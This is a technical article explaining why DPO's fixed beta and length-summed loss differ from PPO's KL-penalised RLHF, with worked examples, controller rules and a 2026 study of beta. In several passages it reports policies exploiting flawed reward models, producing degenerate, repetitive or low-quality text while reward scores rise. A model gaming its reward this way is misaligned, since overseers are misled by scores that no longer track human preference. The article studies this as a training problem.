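# Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization Compared with PPO: The Fixed KL Coefficient and Instability on Long Responses

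## The KL penalty, PPO and DPO in outline

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the judgments, then use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. It spread quickly once people had found settings that worked. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

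Critics make two complaints about DPO. First, the developer sets a coefficient, beta, before the run and it stays fixed, while nothing in the run measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Second, DPO's loss adds up a quantity over every token of a response, so long responses can distort it. Both complaints stem from the objective that DPO shares with PPO, which is a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

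### Probabilities, pairs and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The policy $\pi$ (the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained) is a probability distribution over responses.

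Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Its probability is their product, 0.09. Logarithms turn the product into a sum: −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, which is the natural logarithm of 0.09. Training code works with the sums because the products soon become too small to handle. For example, a response of 500 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of about $10^{-150}$, but a log-probability of about −347.

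The training data consist of preference pairs. Each has a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the subscripts standing for "win" and "lose". People disagree about such pairs fairly often. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. It makes sense, then, to treat a preference as a matter of probability, and the usual way to do so is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r$, and that

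$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, people are predicted to choose each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the prediction is that people choose the better response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because only the difference matters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, could therefore shift their reward model's scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. DPO's derivation also depends on the prediction using only the difference between rewards.

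Developers build the reward model in the RLHF pipeline from a model already trained on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They add an output layer that produces a single number and minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of responses, where $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

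### The objective and its penalty

Reward alone is a poor thing to train on. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, printed what a model wrote when they rewarded positive sentiment, as a classifier scored it, and left out any penalty. The continuations of a novel began "These These These sound flowed instantly" and went on in that vein. A reward model is an approximation, good on text like the text it learned from, and a policy under enough pressure will find the places where the approximation breaks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still gives this as the reason for the standard objective:

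$$\text{maximise over }\pi:\qquad \text{average reward}\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The average runs over the prompts in the dataset and over the responses that the policy writes to them. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the SFT model from which the policy starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

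$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is the log-ratio of a response, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Averaging the log-ratios of responses sampled from the policy gives an estimate of the KL. A single log-ratio can be positive or negative, but the KL itself is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

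The KL is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it increases greatly when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never have produced. Responses that the policy has stopped producing add almost nothing to the KL.

Beta controls how strongly the KL term penalizes this movement, or drift. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to what the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it for coherence and relevance, since they asked labelers to judge only style. In the same project, a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the policy learned overnight to write fluent text of exactly the kind that labelers had instructions to rate lowest. Staying close to natural language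 kept the text readable but could not correct the wrong reward.

### How PPO pursues the objective

A PPO run is a cycle. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each response as a whole. The policy and the reference model then each compute the log-probability of every token in it, and the difference between the two, times beta, becomes a penalty on that token. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out the bookkeeping, the score goes on the last token only, while every token carries its own penalty. Since log-probabilities add, the token penalties sum to beta times the log-ratio of the whole response, and the total, with $x$ and $y$ left out to keep it short, is

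$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Averaged over the policy's responses, this is exactly the objective above.

PPO then updates the policy. Another network, the value model or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. The update makes tokens more probable if they led to more reward than predicted, and less probable if they led to less. PPO clips the update so that the new policy cannot move far from the one that generated the batch. Clipping limits only the size of each step, so the policy can still move far over many steps. The KL penalty instead grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model.

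After the update, the policy writes a new batch. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, which makes between two and four thousand rounds. Each round also produces a new estimate of the KL. Some PPO implementations use an adaptive controller to raise or lower beta based on that estimate, while others keep beta constant. PPO is computationally demanding because a run uses four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value model) and the policy has to generate text throughout.

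### From the same objective to DPO

DPO comes from asking what the best possible policy under this objective would look like, and then working backwards. Take a single prompt and write the KL inside the average, so that the quantity to maximise is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\frac{r}{\beta}\right]=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

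This is nearly a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not come to 1. Call its sum $Z(x)$, the normaliser, and divide by it. The denominator is now a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and the expression becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the KL reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is

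$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In words: multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale.

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C.

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum at beta = 1 | Optimum at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7844 | 0.99997 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1731 | 0.00003 |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | 0.0425 | below $10^{-9}$ |
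| Average reward | | 0.300 | 0.742 | 1.000 |
| KL to reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.192 | 0.693 |

At beta = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359, 0.3, and 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. They sum to $Z$ = 1.733, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the values in the column. A policy that always wrote A would get a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.693, for a net of 0.307, barely more than the reference model's 0.300. The optimal policy nets 0.550. At beta = 0.1, the penalty for always writing A is only 0.07, and the optimal policy writes A almost every time.

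The KL levels off at 0.693 because the reference model gave A a probability of one half, so a policy that always produces A has a KL of $-\log 0.5$. The KL can grow much larger on real text. The 500-token response from earlier had a log-probability of −347, so a policy that always produced it would have a KL of 347 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues had already written down the same optimum in 2019, four years before DPO, and used it to check how close PPO came. Nobody can compute it directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. In their setup, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, there are more than $10^{112}$ possible responses.

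Rafailov and colleagues got around the sum by solving for the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is still there, and still impossible to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference that contains a policy and a reference model and no reward model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, and the result is DPO's loss for one pair:

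$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

$\Delta$ is the margin, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A response's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio, and the loss is the reward model's loss with this implicit reward in place of the learned score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward function can be written in this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

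The three-response example shows this. At beta = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55, which are the rewards 1, 0 and −1, each lowered by $\log Z$ = 0.55. The margin between the log-ratios of A and C is 2. At beta = 0.1 the margin is 20, and multiplying it by beta gives 2 again. Both policies therefore predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time, but the smaller beta requires a log-ratio margin ten times as large to represent the same preference.

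When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693 (the KL above has the same value by coincidence, because of the 0.5). At the optimum, the loss is 0.127 for a pair in which A is preferred to C and 2.127 for a pair with the opposite label. If opposite labels make up 12% of the comparisons, as Bradley-Terry predicts, the average loss is lowest at $\beta\Delta=2$. If the dataset happens to contain none, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

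### What a DPO run computes

For each pair of responses, the loss uses the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed in a single pass over the dataset before training, which Lambert estimates halves peak memory use. The policy doesn't generate any responses during training. In their sample code, Rafailov and colleagues describe beta as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty", but the function doesn't compute a KL divergence or subtract a penalty.

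*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), a paper on RLHF for summarization, describes DPO and a related method as approaches that "eliminate the explicit reward model and KL penalty". That is a fair description of the code, but it leaves out that the loss is derived from an objective with a KL term. Without that term, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, whatever the reference model says. There would be no formula to solve for the reward, and neither beta nor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would appear in the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better description, calling the constraint implicit and built in through the reference model.

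Beta also does not hold the KL in place during training, because DPO's loss does not measure the KL. The loss uses log-ratios computed on responses in the dataset, while the KL is an average over responses that the policy generates itself. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course, calls DPO's final KL distance "static", fixed by the dataset and the chosen beta, in contrast to the penalty that online methods such as PPO apply to each fresh sample. That accurately describes the solution to DPO's objective, but a given run may not reach it.

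Suppose the dataset in the example compared only A with C. At beta = 1, the optimal policy has a KL of 0.19. A policy that gave B a probability of 0.9 and split the rest between A and C in the same ratio as the optimal policy would have the same loss but a KL of 0.81.

Rafailov and colleagues reported KL figures for DPO in a test on film reviews. They gave each PPO run a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats. DPO has no such setting, so they gave each DPO run a beta between 0.05 and 5 and measured the policy's KL on a set of test prompts every 100 training steps. They plotted reward against these KL measurements but did not use the measurements in the loss.

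## How PPO sets and adjusts its KL coefficient

DPO is criticized for keeping beta fixed, whereas PPO's KL coefficient can be adjusted during training. Researchers have devised two rules for adjusting it, each for a different KL term, but many of the best-known PPO runs on language models used neither.

### Two KL terms with one name

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where there was no reference model to stay close to. They measured the KL divergence between $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that collected the latest batch, and the updated policy. They wanted to train on each batch for several passes, but without some restraint this often changed the policy destructively in a single update.

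Their main remedy was clipping. As an alternative they tried a penalty of beta times this KL, and reset beta after every update. With $d$ for the measured KL and $d_{\text{targ}}$ for the target, the rule is

$$\beta\leftarrow 2\beta\ \text{ if } d>1.5\,d_{\text{targ}},\qquad \beta\leftarrow \beta/2\ \text{ if } d<d_{\text{targ}}/1.5$$

Between those limits, beta stays the same. Schulman and colleagues adjusted beta because one value rarely suits different problems, or even a single problem throughout training, since conditions change as the policy learns. They chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them. The starting value of beta hardly mattered either, since four doublings would correct a value 16 times too small.

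*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compared clipping with adaptive and fixed KL penalties on seven robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping reached 0.82 at its best setting. The adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the target, and the fixed penalty between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on beta. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39. Adapting beta gained very little over a well-chosen constant, and clipping beat both. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the doubling rule for beta, in a new policy-optimisation method with a target of 0.02 nats.

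The penalty in RLHF instead depends on the policy's distance from the frozen reference model, which can grow large even when every update is small. For example, a policy's only action might be to draw a number from a normal distribution of fixed width. The KL between two such policies is proportional to the square of the distance between their means. If every update shifts the mean by the same amount in the same direction, with a KL of 0.01 nats between consecutive policies, the policy is 1 nat from its starting point after ten updates and 100 nats after a hundred.

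The limit on each update and the KL to the reference model are easy to confuse because both have been called a "trust region". The term originally meant a limit on each update, as in Trust Region Policy Optimization, the algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the KL to the reference model "the trust region of RLHF", and its PPO loss also limits each update by clipping.

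*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an intermediate method that retrains the reward model between rounds of PPO and, after each round, measures the KL from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. The paper notes that this weakens the penalty. To check whether a weaker penalty alone explained the method's gains, the researchers tuned beta in ordinary PPO, which raised PPO's score but not to the new method's level.

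### The 2019 controller

Ziegler and colleagues brought adaptive control to the KL that matters for the comparison with DPO, the one between the policy and the reference model. With $d$ now standing for that KL, their rule has two parts:

$$e=\min\Big(0.2,\ \max\big(-0.2,\ d/d_{\text{targ}}-1\big)\Big),\qquad \beta\leftarrow(1+K_\beta\,e)\,\beta$$

To update the KL coefficient, beta, PPO first subtracts the target KL from the measured KL, divides the difference by the target, and clips the resulting relative error, $e$, to between -0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies beta by $1 + K_\beta e$, where the gain $K_\beta$ is set to 0.1.

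They held the KL at a common target because runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. A policy that moves further from the reference model can collect more reward, so a higher score might reflect a better method or merely more drift. Using a common target removed that ambiguity. The variation between seeds also shows that choosing beta does not determine the final KL, even in PPO, where the penalty acts on fresh samples throughout training.

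Suppose the target KL divergence is 6 nats, as it was for the task of writing vivid descriptions, and a batch has a KL of 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2. Multiplying by the gain of 0.1 gives 0.02, so beta rises by 2%.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | Change in beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2% |
| 5.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | none |
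| 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +1% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +2% |
| 60 | 9 | 0.2 | +2% |

At 2% per update, beta takes about 35 updates to double ($1.02^{35} \approx 2$). With batches of 1,024 continuations, that is about 36,000 continuations, or just under 2% of the run. Beta grows at this rate whether the KL is 9 nats or 60. Given the same target, the 2017 rule would leave beta unchanged between 4 and 9 nats and double it immediately above 9.

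Later papers changed the details. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which presents a library and a benchmark for training language models with reinforcement learning, generally used a gain of 0.2, which cuts the doubling time to about 18 updates. *PowerGenie* (2026) trains a model with PPO to design power-converter circuits and multiplies beta by $e^{\alpha(\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}})}$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast beta changes. It doesn't clip the error, so a large overshoot produces a large correction, but it keeps beta between a minimum and a maximum.

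*Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, adjusts beta with a PID controller, a method from industrial engineering. The controller responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing, in order to keep the KL between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token. According to the paper, this settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule.

### What a controller can hold steady

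This kind of controller reacts late. Beta starts to rise only after the KL exceeds the target, and a higher beta has no effect until the policy has trained with it for some updates. Beta then keeps rising while the KL is above the target, even if the KL is already falling. By the time the KL reaches the target, beta may be too high, and the KL then falls below the target until the controller has brought beta back down. The extra terms in *Pixelis* are meant to reduce this overshoot.

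A slow rule also gives the starting value more influence than it had in 2017. If the initial beta is 16 times too small, correcting it at 2% per update takes about 140 updates, and the policy can change a lot in that time. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) used PPO with adaptive KL control to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write in combinations of styles, such as negative and informal. Even so, they searched for a good initial coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that finished with a KL above 20 because, in their experience, high values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The controller evidently had not kept all their runs in an acceptable range.

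The controller also responds only to an estimated average KL. Suppose that in a batch of 1,024 responses, 1,014 have a log-ratio of 5 and the other ten have a log-ratio of about 107. The mean is about 6 nats, so with a target of 6 the error is essentially zero and beta does not change, even though the policy wrote ten responses that the reference model would practically never have written. At a beta of 0.05, each of those ten incurs a penalty of about 5.4 units of reward, but if the reward model overrates such a response by more than that, training will still make it more probable.

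A controller can hold the KL divergence at its target even if the target is a poor one. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using different values of beta to vary the degree of optimisation, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers liked the summaries less, but the reward model still predicted too favourable a response, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The point at which further optimisation makes summaries worse depends on the reward model, so researchers have to evaluate the trained policies to find out whether a target such as 10 nats is too high.

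### Fixed coefficients from the start

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used both adaptive and fixed KL coefficients. For their style tasks, a controller adjusted the coefficient, beta, to keep the KL divergence near a target of 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for positive sentiment. For summarization, they kept beta constant, at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. A slide in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on post-training, begins its history of beta with this controller and says that the first paper on RLHF for language models "did not fix β", which is true only of the style tasks.

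Most of the well-known later work kept beta constant. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 0.05 in both of their main runs. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) reports 0.02 for most runs and 0.01 and 0.03 for some early experiments. The researchers chose the value "in an ad-hoc way to target a KL range we deemed reasonable", so they were in effect adjusting beta by hand between runs, whereas the controller adjusts it during a run.

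*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, tested the KL coefficient more systematically. Human ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2, even though training mixed in pretraining data, which also pushed the policy toward ordinary text.

These numbers do not form a trend, because beta converts nats into units of reward and each project scales its rewards differently. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1 under the starting model, so a response with a log-ratio of 10 loses 0.3 standard deviations of reward at a beta of 0.03 and a full standard deviation at 0.1. A team whose reward model gives scores spread twice as widely needs twice the beta for the same effect.

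Finding a workable constant can take some effort. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that PPO could still become unstable and fail despite the penalty, and that the researchers resorted to a grid search over the learning rate, the KL coefficient and other settings. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller coefficient gave a higher final reward, as expected from the objective, and they took 0.05 as the smallest value for their comparison. The 2025 paper on off-policy reward modeling also calls 0.05 a default. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes another alternative to PPO, lists a KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO and a beta of 0.05 for DPO in its settings for summarizing Reddit posts. Both coefficients were constant, so that comparison does not show how adaptive PPO performs against fixed DPO.

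### The penalty in 2026

Lambert sums up current practice as a return to "a small static β" or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term at all. Part of his evidence comes from two codebases. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, contained an implementation of the 2019 controller up to version 0.11.4, and the maintainers removed it when they rewrote the PPO code. The release notes for version 0.12.0, *Major and breaking changes*, confirm that they removed the old PPO trainer and gave its name to the newer one. They said they replaced it to make the interface consistent across the library's trainers, so the deletion is weak evidence that anyone had found the controller harmful. The other codebase, open-instruct, applies a constant of 0.05 directly in the loss.

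Other libraries still offer the controller. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* takes an initial coefficient, a target and a "horizon" that controls how quickly beta changes, and its documentation cites the section of the 2019 paper that gives the formula. OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* has a class with the same name and the same three settings. Adaptive control is a minority practice, but some of this year's papers, including *PowerGenie* and *Pixelis*, still use it.

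Several recent recipes have no KL penalty to adjust. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agentic work, says that its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" when training the model on mathematics, science, code and tool use. That stage uses a form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value model and scores each response against others written for the same prompt. The reward is binary, correct or not. A later stage trains on general conversation with a mixture of rules and reward models, and the report does not specify whether that stage uses a KL term. The report also sets $\beta=2$, but this $\beta$ is a bound on the mismatch between two sets of probabilities for the same token, not a KL coefficient.

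That mismatch arises because large training systems use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. GLM-5's training ignores any token for which the ratio of the two probabilities falls outside the range from ½ to 2. As in 2017, this restraint applies between the policy being trained and the policy that produced the samples, and it doesn't involve the frozen reference model. Lambert thinks developers of tool-using agents now focus on the gap between these two policies because, on long tasks, it does more damage than distance from the starting model. By his account, Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 were also trained without a KL penalty or a reference model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* likewise sets beta to zero in its configuration for reproducing GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

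Most of these recipes train largely on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct or a test passes. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. For RLHF, however, his book chapter *Regularization* describes the KL penalty against a reference policy as the most popular restraint, still used in most implementations as of 2026. DPO learns from human preferences, so the relevant comparison is with RLHF, where the usual alternative to DPO is PPO with a small constant beta.

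### What PPO can do that DPO cannot

If PPO and DPO both usually run with a constant beta, the difference between them lies in what beta multiplies. In PPO, it multiplies the log-ratios of responses that the current policy has just generated. When the average log-ratio rises from 6 to 20, the average penalty at a constant beta of 0.05 rises from 0.3 to 1.0. The penalty also applies to new kinds of response as soon as the policy begins to produce them. DPO's loss has no term for responses outside the dataset, as the example with responses A, B and C showed.

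Fresh samples also make the KL easy to measure, and a training run can record it even without penalising it. Lambert shows an example in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with GRPO for about a million responses at a beta of zero. The reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy. He says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. A developer who sees one can stop the run, raise beta or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

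None of this is automatic. A PPO developer cannot measure the KL without a reference model, and one who logs it may never look at the curve. A DPO developer can also measure the KL by pausing training periodically and generating responses to a set of test prompts, as Rafailov and colleagues did every 100 steps. However, this adds a sampling step to DPO, whose main attraction is that it does not need one.

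## Choosing beta and the learning rate for a DPO run

A developer has to fix beta before a DPO run starts, and two papers from 2026 disagree about what a smaller value does. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service at betas of 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. It treats a smaller beta as stronger pressure from the preferences, and so reports the reciprocal of each value. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) says that a smaller beta weakens the preference signal and a larger one can make the updates too aggressive. Both effects are real, because beta enters the gradient of DPO's loss in two places that work against each other.

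### Beta's two roles in the gradient

DPO's loss for a pair depends on the policy's parameters only through the margin $\Delta$, so the slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ controls how strongly the pair changes the policy. Writing the loss as $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$ and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

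The beta in front scales every update. The other factor, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, starts training at one half and falls toward zero as the margin grows. It falls sooner when beta is large, so the beta inside the sigmoid sets the margin at which a pair stops contributing. The table gives the size of the slope at two values of beta.

| Margin | Slope at beta = 0.1 | Slope at beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
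| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

The larger beta gives updates that are ten times as strong at first. The two betas give equally strong updates at a margin of about 31. By a margin of 100, the larger beta's updates have almost vanished, while the smaller beta's updates still have more than half their initial strength.

Rafailov and colleagues describe $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ as a weight that is higher for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly. A pair with a margin $\Delta$ of −30 has a weight of 0.95 at a beta of 0.1 but 0.57 at 0.01. A large beta concentrates training on the pairs the policy still gets wrong, including any that a labeler marked incorrectly. A very small beta has the opposite problem because every pair keeps a weight near one half, even if the policy already separates it well. Rafailov and colleagues reported that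 a naive version of the method without this weight could make the model degenerate.

*ξ-DPO* (2026) finds the same double role in SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token and has no reference model. At a margin of 0.5, SimPO's gradient is close to zero with a beta of 10 but not with a beta of 5. SimPO's betas are much larger than DPO's because they multiply per-token averages instead of sums, so a beta that works for SimPO doesn't indicate what will work for DPO.

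Beta also has a statistical meaning, which complicates reading it as a KL coefficient. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lets the noise vary and shows that DPO's beta is then a ratio, $\beta=\lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient on the KL penalty and $s$ is the scale of the noise. The two cannot be estimated separately from preference data alone. For the same $\lambda$, noisier labels require a smaller beta. A KL coefficient also does not carry over from PPO to DPO, because in PPO it depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats beta as both the strength of a KL penalty and the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts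 preferences, and proposes varying it from pair to pair.

### How far a run gets at a fixed learning rate

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a smaller beta always means larger margins. But a run may stop well short of the optimum, or may have no finite optimum to reach if the dataset contains no conflicting labels. In either case, where the policy ends up depends on when the updates become too small to matter.

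Kruzhilov turns this into a formula by supposing that a pair stops moving the policy once its slope falls below some tolerance $\tau$. The tolerance stands for several things at once: the noise from training on small batches, the decay of the learning rate and the end of the run. Since $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$, the stopping condition gives

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1+e^{\beta\Delta}=\frac{\beta}{\tau}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

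The formula applies only when beta is greater than $2\tau$. The slope is steepest at the start, where it equals $\beta/2$. If beta is below $2\tau$, the slope is below the tolerance from the first step, so under the model, the policy learns nothing. Kruzhilov calls this range of beta the dead zone.

Just above $2\tau$, the predicted margin rises steeply with beta. Setting the derivative of $\Delta^*$ to zero gives $\log v=1+1/v$, where $v=\beta/\tau-1$. The only solution is $v\approx3.59$, so the margin peaks at $\beta\approx4.6\tau$. Beyond that, the margin falls because the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the shrinking $1/\beta$.

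Kruzhilov tested the prediction on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's dataset of human preference judgments. He trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 36,000 pairs with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and batches of 24. He used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. The main comparison covered four betas from 0.0005 to 0.01, with five random seeds each. At the first logged step, the average gradient size was proportional to beta to within about 2%, which matches the formula.

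As beta decreased, the final KL rose and then fell. It was 0.54 nats per token at a beta of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, which agrees with the usual expectation that a smaller beta permits more drift, but it dropped to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.04 at 0.0005. In a denser sweep, the KL peaked at a beta between 0.0025 and 0.003, which corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.0006. The next table compares the margins that the formula predicts for that tolerance with the averages that Kruzhilov measured on 1,920 held-out pairs.

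| Beta | Predicted margin | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none (below $2\tau$) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 51 | not run | not run |

For a beta of 0.001, putting the numbers into the formula gives −405, but this only means that the condition $\beta>2\tau$ has failed.

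The predicted margins are about three times too large. Kruzhilov expects a gap, because the formula gives the upper limit for one idealised pair while the measurements average over many different pairs. He therefore compares only the shapes of the two curves, refitting the tolerance $\tau$ slightly and multiplying the prediction by 0.35. The match is close near the peak (about 150 against 152) and looser elsewhere, with about 60 against 45 at a beta of 0.02 and 7 against 12 at 0.3. Because he fitted $\tau$ to the same sweep, the agreement shows that the formula can describe these runs, but testing whether it can predict others would require a new dataset.

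The name "dead zone" is also too strong, because the policy drifted further at a beta of 0.001, where the model predicts no learning, than at 0.02. Kruzhilov notes that random updates in the zone can still move the policy.

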